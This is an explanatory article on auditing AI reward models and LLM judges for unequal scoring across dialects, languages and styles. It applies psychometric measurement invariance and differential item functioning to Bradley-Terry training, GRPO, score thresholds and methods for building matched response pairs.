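# Testing whether AI reward models measure quality equally across dialects, styles and groups

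## Reward models and the idea of equal measurement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response to a prompt. The score is meant to represent the response's quality, which can mean helpfulness, correctness, or a mixture of the two, depending on what the developers want to measure. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, to pick one answer out of several, and to decide which texts to keep as training data. If a reward model gives lower scores to responses in one dialect, language or style than to equally good responses in another, the difference affects all of these uses.

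Psychologists and exam designers have long asked whether a test gives the same score to people of equal ability from different groups. They study this human form of the problem under the names measurement invariance and differential item functioning.

### How a reward model works

Reward models in their current form come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they are usually built. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a text into one number. The resulting model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y).

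The training data consist of pairs. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs:

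Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The predicted chance that an annotator picks y_c is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when y_c leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The loss is about 0.13 when y_c leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so training pushes the scores towards the annotators' order. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical large reward model, which was trained from a 72-billion-parameter language model in one pass through the preference pairs. Its developers treated the resulting score as a proxy for "quality".

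This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute value. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the loss also doesn't set a common scale across prompts. Nor does it account for fairness between groups. If annotators tended to reject responses in some dialect because of the dialect, scoring that dialect lower would reduce the loss, so training would teach the model to do so.

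Developers use the scores in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In filtering, developers keep only the responses that score above a fixed threshold, and the acceptance rate is the share they keep.

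The same bias does different damage in best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning and filtering. Suppose a reward model takes half a point off every response in a certain dialect. In best-of-N sampling, this can change which response wins if only some of the candidates for a prompt are in that dialect, but not if all of them are. In reinforcement learning, it makes the chatbot less likely to write in the dialect at all. A filter whose threshold was set using other text will discard good responses in the dialect if their scores would otherwise have been less than half a point above the threshold.

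An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts, with no training on preference pairs for the purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats, in which the judge rates a single response (say, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity), compares two responses and names the better one, or rates a response against a reference answer. Judge prompts often explicitly request equal treatment. One that Lambert reproduces, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the responses, but testing is needed to show whether the judge does so.

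Papers differ on whether a prompted LLM judge counts as a generative reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) separates prompted judges from both scalar reward models and generative reward models, which developers train to write out a judgement before giving a verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model. Distinguishing trained scorers from prompted judges is useful because they produce different kinds of output. A trained scorer gives an unbounded number with no verbal meaning, while a judge usually gives a whole number on a scale described in the prompt. Evidence of bias in one does not establish bias in the other.

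### Measurement invariance

Nobody observes ability directly. Examiners observe answers and infer the ability behind them, and the same holds for the quality of a response. The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of equal measurement in 1993. With X for the observed score and F for its distribution, it reads:

F(X | quality, group) = F(X | quality)

The formula means that responses of the same quality have the same distribution of scores, whatever their dialect or style. Groups can still differ in quality, and so in their average scores. Thissen notes in *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* that Meredith took the formula from Gideon Mellenbergh, who had used it in 1989 to define the absence of bias in a test item.

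The definition requires the whole distribution of scores at each level of quality to match across groups. Cole and Lacey, in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, contrast it with a weaker condition, first-order invariance, which requires only the expected scores at each level to match. The difference matters for a filter that passes responses scoring above a threshold. Suppose responses of equal quality from two groups have an expected score of 2, and the threshold is 3. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other, about 2% of the first group's responses pass and about 16% of the second's.

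To break the condition into parts, psychometricians write each observed score as a straight-line function of the hidden property:

X_j = ν_j + λ_j · quality + ε_j

The subscript j marks one of several measures, such as the questions on a test. The intercept ν_j is the score at zero on the quality scale, the slope λ_j is the rise in score per unit of quality, and ε_j is an error term. Invariance has levels, each of which adds an equality requirement to the one before.

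| Level | What is equal across groups | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which measures reflect which hidden property | No amounts yet, but the measures have the same make-up in each group |
| Metric | Also the slopes | How quality varies and correlates with other things within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average quality |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of observed scores as well as their averages |

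Cole and Lacey write that if configural invariance fails, the groups cannot be compared at all. If metric invariance holds, an improvement of a given size raises the reward model's score equally in both groups. Concluding that one group's responses are better on average also requires scalar invariance, because the intercepts may differ under metric invariance alone. Many authors call the metric level "weak" and the scalar level "strong", but Thissen shows that others use these words for different levels, so the names in the table are safer.

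Real instruments rarely pass every level for every measure. When some slopes or intercepts agree and others do not, researchers call this partial invariance. Cole and Lacey find no single right answer to how much agreement is enough.

### Differential item functioning and impact

The second tradition grew out of educational testing, where the task was to find and remove unfair exam questions, so it examines one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Cole and Lacey give an example from a study of 198 autistic children, whose parents filled in a questionnaire about anxiety. At the same level of social anxiety, parents were less likely to tick items such as "is shy" if their child scored high on a separate measure of social communication, so these items were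 measuring something besides anxiety.

DIF is uniform when the group difference is the same at every level of the measured property, and non-uniform when it changes with that level. In the equation above, uniform DIF corresponds to a difference in intercepts, and non-uniform DIF typically corresponds to a difference in slopes. In *Differential Item Functioning by Multiple Variables using Moderated Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, Student and McCormick work through an example that compares pupils who are eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches with pupils who are not. Eligibility lowers an item's intercept by 0.5 and its slope by 0.3, both measured in log-odds of a correct answer. Among pupils of average ability, the item is therefore 0.5 harder for those who are eligible. An analysis that reported only the average difference would miss that this disadvantage grows to 1.1 at two standard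 deviations above average ability and becomes an advantage of 0.1 at two below.

Impact is the name for a real difference between groups in the measured property itself. It can concern the average or the spread. Test designers do not try to remove impact, but they have to account for it, because it produces gaps in scores that look just like bias. When the slopes are equal, the arithmetic is simple:

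gap in average scores = slope × gap in average quality + gap in intercepts

The left side is observable. The two terms on the right are not separately observable without some independent hold on quality.

In an invented example, a reward model scores 100 responses in plain prose and 100 in bulleted lists on the same scale. Each response is either strong or weak, and 40 of the prose responses and 80 of the lists are strong.

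| Case | Prose: strong / weak | Lists: strong / weak | Prose average | List average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Uniform DIF | 3 / 1 | 2.2 / 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Non-uniform DIF | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With no bias, the averages differ by 0.8, and the whole gap is impact, meaning that the lists score higher because more of them are good. In the second case, the reward model takes 0.8 off every list's score, which makes the averages equal. In the third, it takes a full point off the strong lists and nothing off the weak ones, and the averages are again equal. An auditor who compared only averages would therefore flag the fair reward model and miss the bias in the other two cases. A filter with a threshold of 2.5 accepts 40 of the prose responses in all three cases, but it accepts 80 lists when there is no bias and none in either biased case.

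Cancellation can also happen between items. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* notes that two items may favour opposite groups and leave the total unchanged. Under a grading rubric, for example, a dialect could lose points on grammar and gain as many on warmth, so the overall grade would show neither effect. The same guide separates adverse DIF, which comes from a fault in the measurement, from benign DIF, which occurs when the property really does appear differently in the two groups. Telling them apart requires people who know the subject and the groups, because no statistic does so reliably.

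### From test-takers to responses

When these ideas are applied to reward models, the response takes the place of the examinee, and its quality takes the place of the examinee's ability. A reward model on its own resembles a rater, such as a teacher marking essays, and the question is whether it is stricter with some groups of responses than with others. When several reward models score the same response, or one model scores it on several rubric criteria, each score can be treated as an item on a test.

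Researchers have already built such models, though mostly for LLM judges. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave each judge four versions of the same grading prompt (the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms) and treated the versions as four items that measure the quality of one text. They did not test for DIF, but they name it as the way to incorporate known biases, such as one toward long answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats each judge in a panel as an item with its own slope and intercept on a shared scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separate all the roles in their study of hate speech. The online comment is the object, the ten survey questions are the items and nine language models are the raters, each with its own severity.

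The concepts from exam testing fit reward models only loosely in several places. An exam has dozens of questions, while a reward model usually returns a single score per response. One score is not enough to identify a structure or to separate a slope from an error, so the configural level does not apply until there are several scores to compare.

The error term also means something different for reward models. A student who takes the same test twice may get different marks, but a scalar reward model run twice on the same text gives essentially the same score. When equally good responses get different scores, the difference comes from features of the texts, such as length or phrasing, that affect the score without affecting quality.

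Groups also differ between exams and reward models. Researchers can't change an examinee's native language and repeat the exam, but they can rewrite a response in another dialect and score both versions, so much of the evidence on reward models comes from matched pairs. The group may also be indicated by the wording of the prompt or by what the user has said about themselves, rather than by the response. What counts as a good answer may then depend on the group. An explanation of a drug's side effects that suits a nurse may be a poor one for a ten-year-old, and a difference in scores would be correct.

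It can be confusing which thing is measuring and which is being measured. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that fairness research treats models as instruments and people as subjects, while in benchmarks the models are the subjects. A reward model is also an instrument, but it measures text, usually written by another model.

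The most serious looseness is in what counts as quality. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* treats the panel's consensus as the hidden variable and distinguishes it from correctness. Choi and colleagues infer the hidden variable from one judge given four versions of a prompt. If every judge on the panel marks down responses in a dialect, or the single judge does so under all four prompts, the statistical model cannot detect the bias and estimates that those responses are worse.

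## Which reward scores can be compared

Not every pair of reward scores can be compared, even by an auditor who knows the exact quality of every response. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that annotators normally judge responses to the same prompt. Each prompt's scores can therefore have their own arbitrary zero point. A comparison is safe only if the zero points cancel out or other evidence fixes them.

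### Why training does not fix a common scale

Take a trained reward model r and make another one by adding a number that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r to the same prompt,

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) − r(x, y_r) − c(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The score difference between the two responses in each training pair is the same under r and r′, so the Bradley-Terry loss is also the same. For example, adding 10 points to the score of every response to a Hindi prompt would not change the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same result for rankings of more than two responses.

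*ResponseRank* (2025) gives a more general condition, that items' scores are comparable only if training comparisons connect the items. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The same applies to languages and dialects that never appear together in a training pair.

The loss permits these prompt constants but doesn't create them. One neural network produces all the scores, and *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) suggests that training on many prompts with few responses each may push it towards scoring all prompts on a single scale. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to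 64% of the variation in the models' scores but practically none of the variation in the human ratings. Part of this gap was related to prompt length. All 17 models in a wider set gave lower scores on average to responses to the longer half of the single-turn prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although the human ratings of the two halves did not differ detectably.

A different loss can put scores for different prompts on the same scale. If developers train the model to predict each response's rating, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores increases the squared error whenever it moves them away from the ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with this kind of loss and with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data, then used each model to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses. With the larger of their two base models, the rating-trained version's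 selections were 0.18 points better on a 0 to 4 scale than the Bradley-Terry version's. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model trained on users' reactions to single responses, but its test conversations came from the same chat log as its training data, so the loss may not fully explain the advantage.

### Four comparisons and what each can detect

An auditor can compare two versions of a response under one prompt by rewriting the response in another dialect and computing r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B). The prompt constant cancels, so if the two versions are equally good, any remaining difference is bias between them. One pair shows the bias at only one level of quality, so separating uniform from non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF) requires pairs of weak responses as well as pairs of strong ones. Because the prompt stays the same, this comparison cannot detect a shift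 that comes from the prompt, such as higher scores for every response to a user who gives her age.

**One response under two prompts.** Holding the response fixed and changing what the user says about herself does expose such a shift, because r(x, y) − r(x′, y) includes c(x) − c(x′). With a single response, though, the auditor can't tell whether the reward model moved every score or came to value this particular response differently. A second response settles it:

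[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)]

The constants cancel here, and what is left is a change in the reward model's preference between y₁ and y₂.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in describing a person as black or white, or as female or male, on tasks where this should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and scored each response under both prompts in the pair. On average, the same response scored 0.24 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.24 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The white prompt raised scores by 0.33 for responses the chatbot had written for that prompt, and by 0.15 for responses it had written for the black prompt. The researchers therefore split the effect into a constant of about 0.24 and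 a bonus of about 0.09 for a response scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15.

**Ranking accuracy within each group** is the usual benchmark figure, the share of pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Suppose a reward model scores two English responses and their translations as follows.

| Response | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
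| Better | 2 | 5 |
| Worse | −1 | 2 |

The better response wins by three points in both languages, so ranking accuracy is 100% and the Bradley-Terry probability is 95% in both. But a filter with a threshold of 1.5 accepts one English response and both translations, and the worse translation scores as high as the better English response. If the auditor translated the prompt too, a constant added to every score for that prompt could account for the whole three-point shift without raising the training loss.

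Ranking accuracy would also fail to detect a wider gap between scores. Translations that scored 4 and −2 would be in the same order as the English originals but twice as far apart. Ranking accuracy can detect bias or noise only if it is large enough to reverse pairs, for instance in a language the reward model handles so poorly that it often prefers the worse answer.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found a real case of the level shift with a loaded question about free speech and hate speech. The reward model ranked the better response first in both English and Ukrainian, but the worse response scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed the common threshold. Across their 23 languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. A model with higher ranking accuracy can even select worse responses. In another of Modrzejewski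 and Radzikowski's training experiments, the version trained without information about each prompt's average rating ranked responses slightly better than the version with it (76.1% against 75.3%), but the top 30% it selected were 0.12 points worse.

**Absolute scores against one threshold.** Any shift in scores, including a prompt constant, changes acceptance rates if it moves responses across the threshold. In the example above, all four responses pass a threshold of −2, so the acceptance rates show no difference, and an auditor should therefore try several thresholds. Impact, a real difference in quality between groups, affects acceptance rates as it does average scores, so a gap is evidence of bias only when the auditor has matched the groups on quality.

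Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each model to keep 30% of the responses in half of HelpSteer, an older dataset of rated responses. For five of the six models, that threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

Agreement figures that pool all prompts can overstate how well a judge compares responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had an LLM judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good responses in general. Choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection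 would have achieved.

### What GRPO cancels

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement learning method that needs no common scale across prompts. The "group" in its name is a set of responses to one prompt, not a dialect or a population. The chatbot writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm standardizes each score within the set:

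A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Responses with a positive A_i, called the advantage, become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Now shift and stretch all the scores in the set, replacing each r_i with a + b·r_i, where b is positive. The mean becomes a + b·mean and the standard deviation is multiplied by b, so

(a + b·r_i − a − b·mean) / (b·standard deviation) = A_i

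The advantages do not change. In practice, programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so stretching the scores does change the advantages very slightly.

A bias between responses in the same set remains. Suppose the chatbot writes a strong and a weak response in standard English, and an equally strong and an equally weak one in another dialect. If the reward model takes one point off for the dialect, each response in that dialect scores one point lower than the equally good response in standard English.

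| Response | Fair score | Advantage | Biased score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, strong | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Standard English, weak | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Dialect, strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Dialect, weak | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

The strong dialect response now gets a third as much encouragement as its standard English equivalent, and the weak dialect response gets three times as much discouragement as its equivalent. If all four responses had been in the dialect, the penalty would have cancelled out and the advantages would still have been 1 and −1.

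The same distinction applies to the prompt experiment by Demir and colleagues. GRPO cancels the constant of 0.24 but not the bonus for responses written to suit the prompt. The constant is also only an average. The typical size of the race effect, ignoring its sign, was 0.51, and GRPO removes only the part of that extra variation that differs between prompts. When Demir and colleagues trained a chatbot with ordinary GRPO, its responses to the two groups became more different in the way the reward model favoured, so they developed a training method that compares rewards across the paired prompts.

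Some variants of GRPO remove fewer scoring differences between prompts. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it removes a constant shift in scores but not a difference in their spread. If a reward model spreads its scores twice as widely for prompts in one language, those prompts produce advantages twice as large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) both explain that Dr. GRPO drops the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. With pass-or-fail scores, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies differences by 3 when seven of eight responses pass and by 2 when four do.

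Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt also doesn't change which chatbot is best when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting chatbot, as it usually does. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that the best chatbot under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies every term for that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. This result describes only the end point of training, and *WildReward* argues that comparable scores still help to keep the training itself stable.

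### Absolute and relative measurement

A shift between groups can be an accident of training, but it can also arise because the scorer grades each group against its own standard. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, illustrate this with an imaginary questionnaire about height. One item reads "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet may think of a women's team and agree, while a man of the same height thinks of a men's team and disagrees. The item has DIF because men and women of the same height answer it differently, even though those who are equally tall relative to their own sex answer alike.

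They call the usual condition absolute measurement invariance, and define a relative version by replacing the property with a person's position within the group:

F(X | position in group, group) = F(X | position in group), where position = (quality − group mean) / group standard deviation

The two conditions can't both hold when the groups differ in the mean or spread of quality, because the same quality then corresponds to different positions within each group. Suppose response quality averages 6 out of 10 in English and 4 in another language, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and an LLM judge scores each response relative to others in its language. A response of quality 5 is scored as one standard deviation below average in English but one above average in the other language. Average responses in the two languages get the same score, even though their quality differs by two points.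 The DIF is uniform in this example because the spreads are equal, but unequal spreads would also change the slope and make it non-uniform.

Zhou and colleagues found that the same content scores higher in languages with less training data. They propose that evaluators have lower expectations in languages they know less well, which is close to relative measurement. Relative measurement fits the direction of the effect, but so would an arbitrary constant added to each language's scores. The two explanations predict different scores for responses written in each language by ordinary chatbots. If the judge grades each response relative to others in the same language, average scores should be similar across languages even where independent raters find a real gap in quality. Equal averages alone would not establish relative measurement because, as Borsboom and colleagues point out, it cannot be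 distinguished from an absence of group differences without a separate criterion.

Relative scoring is a fault for some purposes but not others. Borsboom and colleagues would keep relative items in some personality tests but not in tests of cognitive ability, where solving a problem means the same thing for everyone. Factual correctness and safety are like cognitive ability in this respect, but a teacher's praise for a beginner's essay may reasonably be relative.

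Developers sometimes make scores relative by subtracting the average score for each prompt, which can discard real information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, where human ratings do differ between prompts. They subtracted the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt and again kept the top 30%. The order of responses within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, and it also fell for two LLM judges. Subtracting each dialect's or language's average score carries the same risk, since it removes real differences in quality (impact) along with bias.

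### Which invariance each use needs

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list which uses of a reward model are affected by a prompt constant. The table extends their list to differences between dialects, styles and other groups.

| Use | What must hold | What does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, all candidates in one dialect or style | Better responses score higher within that dialect or style | Any shift or positive stretch common to the candidates |
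| Best-of-N, candidates in several dialects or styles | Equally good candidates get equal scores, and better ones higher scores | Any shift or positive stretch common to the candidates |
| GRPO, responses in several dialects or styles | Equally good responses to a prompt get equal scores | A shift or positive stretch common to all responses to the prompt |
| GRPO, group indicated in the prompt | Standardized differences between responses are the same under either wording | A shift or positive stretch that depends only on the prompt |
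| Dr. GRPO | As for GRPO, and score differences have the same size across prompts | A shift common to all responses to the prompt |
| Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts | Equally good responses get equal scores despite the chatbots' different styles | A constant for each prompt |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of a mixed pool | One scale across all prompts and groups | The same increasing transformation of every score |
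| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | At each level of quality, the same chance of passing in every group | Changes that move no score across the threshold |
| Comparing the average quality of groups | Scalar invariance: equal slopes and intercepts | The same shift of every score |

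## How to establish that two responses are equally good

To test whether a reward model gives equally good responses equal scores, an auditor first needs a set of such responses. One way to get them is to rewrite a response in another dialect, language or style and assume that its quality stays the same. This goes wrong when the rewrite changes something else as well. The other way is to collect existing responses from each group and match them on a measure of quality, such as a correct answer or a human rating. The matches are unreliable when that measure is noisy or biased.

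### Converting text by rule

Several research tools convert standard American English (SAE) into other dialects by applying grammatical rules. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for African American Language (AAL), which some papers call AAE or AAVE. One rule drops forms of "to be", so that "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Another removes possessive endings, so that "Rolanda's bed" becomes "Rolanda bed".

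Three AAL speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. For each of the ten grammatical rules they checked, a majority accepted at least 91.4% of the changes. All three accepted between 57.9% and 85.3%, depending on the rule. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many errors came from applying a rule too widely. For example, the possessive rule should not change a brand name such as Reese's Pieces.

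The speakers judged VALUE's grammar but not its second step, which swaps words using a dictionary of 1,988 pairs learned from tweets. One of its replacements for "probably" is "def", which usually means "definitely". A medical answer that changes from "probably" to "definitely" becomes less accurate, so a good reward model should score it lower.

Errors also add up over a text. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 50 English dialects and had native speakers judge 92 rules. Every rule was more than 81% accurate, and 74 were more than 95% accurate. But accuracy for whole questions was only 82.7% in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the rules make more changes per question. If each change has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a text with eight changes has a 66% chance of being entirely right, and one with 20 changes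 has a 36% chance. Only one of the 72 speakers spoke urban African American English, so the evidence on AAL is thin.

Another converter, PhonATe, changes spellings to represent AAL pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that AAL-speaking linguistics students rated its conversions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues applied VALUE's rules and then PhonATe's to RewardBench, a benchmark of paired chatbot responses, so the same text could contain errors from both programs. They also had to assume that the better response in each pair stayed better after conversion.

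### Why unnatural text can pass for dialect bias

When only one version of a response has gone through a converter, the score difference has two parts:

converted score − original score = effect of the dialect + effect of conversion errors

A reward model with no bias against AAL would still give the converted version a lower score if it penalised the errors. One of the responses that Mire and colleagues converted contains "uploat" in place of "upload". Misspellings can lower a reward model's score. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave −7.6 to a film review after the researchers had added typos to 30% of its words, and −5.6 to almost the same review with the spelling corrected. Mire and colleagues also tested that reward model on AAL.

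Some unusual spellings, such as "wit" for "with", are part of how people write AAL, so removing them all would not solve the problem. An auditor could instead ask AAL speakers to rate how natural each converted response sounds, then check whether the score gap persists among the most natural ones. Adding a similar number of meaningless misspellings to the SAE versions would show roughly how much of the gap comes from spelling alone.

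Even a flawless conversion can be unrepresentative. VALUE inserts dialect features wherever its rules allow, while real speakers use more or fewer of them depending on the setting. Ziems, Chen and colleagues warn that the density may look exaggerated, so they built a second test set, for which AAL speakers either confirmed that a conversion was natural or wrote their own version. The speakers' own versions made up between 19% and 48% of the set, depending on the task. A sentiment classifier trained on SAE correctly classified 94.6% of the original film reviews, 92.4% of the converted ones and 92.0% of those in the speakers' set. Ungrammatical conversions are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but exaggerated density still might, because about two-thirds of the film-review sentences in the speakers' set were VALUE's conversions, unchanged.

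Researchers can also check automatically whether a conversion has kept the meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with a maximum of 1. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found similarities above 0.98 between SAE sentences and their Multi-VALUE conversions into five dialects. Translations of the same sentences and copies with random character changes all scored lower. AAL tweets and their human rewrites in SAE scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

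This check can rule out gross changes of meaning, which is how Yang uses it, but it can't establish equal quality. Randomly swapping characters in the tweets gave a similarity of 0.956, higher than that of the human rewrites, even though it fills a text with typing errors. A text can therefore have high similarity and still contain the kind of damage that lowers reward scores. The check may also miss the change from "probably" to "def", which affects only one word. And the embedding model could be less accurate on AAL than on SAE, in which case a low similarity would not prove that the meaning had changed.

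### Rewriting and translation by people

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 human-written pairs. Most were AAL tweets that people had rewritten in SAE. The rest came from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas and colleagues, 2023), which collected AAL texts from various regions and contexts. The AAL in these pairs is natural, but a rewriter may have tidied the SAE version or made it stiffer, so any artefact is now in the SAE text.

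The reward models clearly preferred SAE on the converted pairs, but their preferences were mixed on the human-written pairs. Conversion errors could explain the difference, but so could the kind of text used. The human-written texts were mostly tweets and came without prompts, so Mire and colleagues paired them with an empty prompt, whose effect on the scores is unknown.

Rewriting in both directions helps separate the effect of dialect from the effect of rewriting. Let d be the effect on the reward score of using AAL rather than SAE, and a the effect of being rewritten. The average AAL-minus-SAE difference is d + a for pairs that began in SAE and d − a for pairs that began in AAL. The average of the two is d if rewriting has the same effect in both directions.

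Professional translation is the equivalent for languages, and it assumes that a skilled translator can preserve a response's helpfulness and correctness along with its meaning. But translators may fix a confusing sentence or a factual slip without mentioning it. If they do so mainly in weak responses, only those responses will improve in translation. A fair reward model would then score only the weak translations higher than their originals, which looks like non-uniform DIF. Instructing translators to keep mistakes and having bilingual raters score both versions would reduce this risk.

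Some responses lose quality even when they are translated well. An explanation of English spelling is less useful in Hindi, and so is advice that assumes the reader files taxes in the United States. An auditor should leave such responses out or match them in another way.

### Rewriting twice with a language model

Language models can rewrite text cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But language models also make changes nobody asked for. Ziems, Chen and colleagues tried a neural model for turning SAE into AAL. Its output was more varied than that of their rules, but it sometimes invented or dropped details. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change only the sentiment.

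Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting each response twice and comparing the two rewrites. Write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of response y that removes some attribute, and Re(y, 1) for one that adds it. For a response that has the attribute, the two possible estimates of its effect on the score are:

single rewrite: r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

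In the single estimate, only one of the two texts has gone through the language model. In the double estimate, both have, so any change the model always makes appears in both texts and cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The review quoted earlier came out as follows.

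| Version | Starts with a vowel | Added typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −2.0, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate and the difference between group averages became more negative. In a second test, the researchers estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's score, which should also be about zero. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, RATE's estimate hardly changed, but the difference between group averages grew sharply.

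On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller estimate for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of reward models' reported bias towards long answers may come from other differences between long and short answers. They also tested a model built to fix several of another model's biases, including its bias towards length. RATE showed less improvement between the two models than comparing averages did.

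Reber and colleagues' proof that the double-rewrite method works relies on two assumptions. The unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues did not test dialect, for which the first assumption is doubtful because a language model may write fluent SAE but stilted AAL. Suppose AAL itself lowers a score by 0.3, stilted writing lowers it by another 0.6, and the model's tidying of SAE raises it by 0.2. If the original is in SAE, a single rewrite gives an estimate of −0.9 and a double rewrite gives −1.1, so the second rewrite moves the estimate further from the true effect of −0.3.

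The attribute changed by rewriting also needs to make sense for the text. When the researchers asked the language model to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative in sentiment, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

### Matching on correct answers, ratings and other scorers

For some tasks the auditor can check quality directly. Yang used a benchmark of mathematics, algorithm, logic and planning problems written in both SAE and AAL, where each answer is either right or wrong. An auditor of a reward model could compare scores across groups, first for correct responses and then for incorrect ones. Making both comparisons also gives a rough test for non-uniform DIF.

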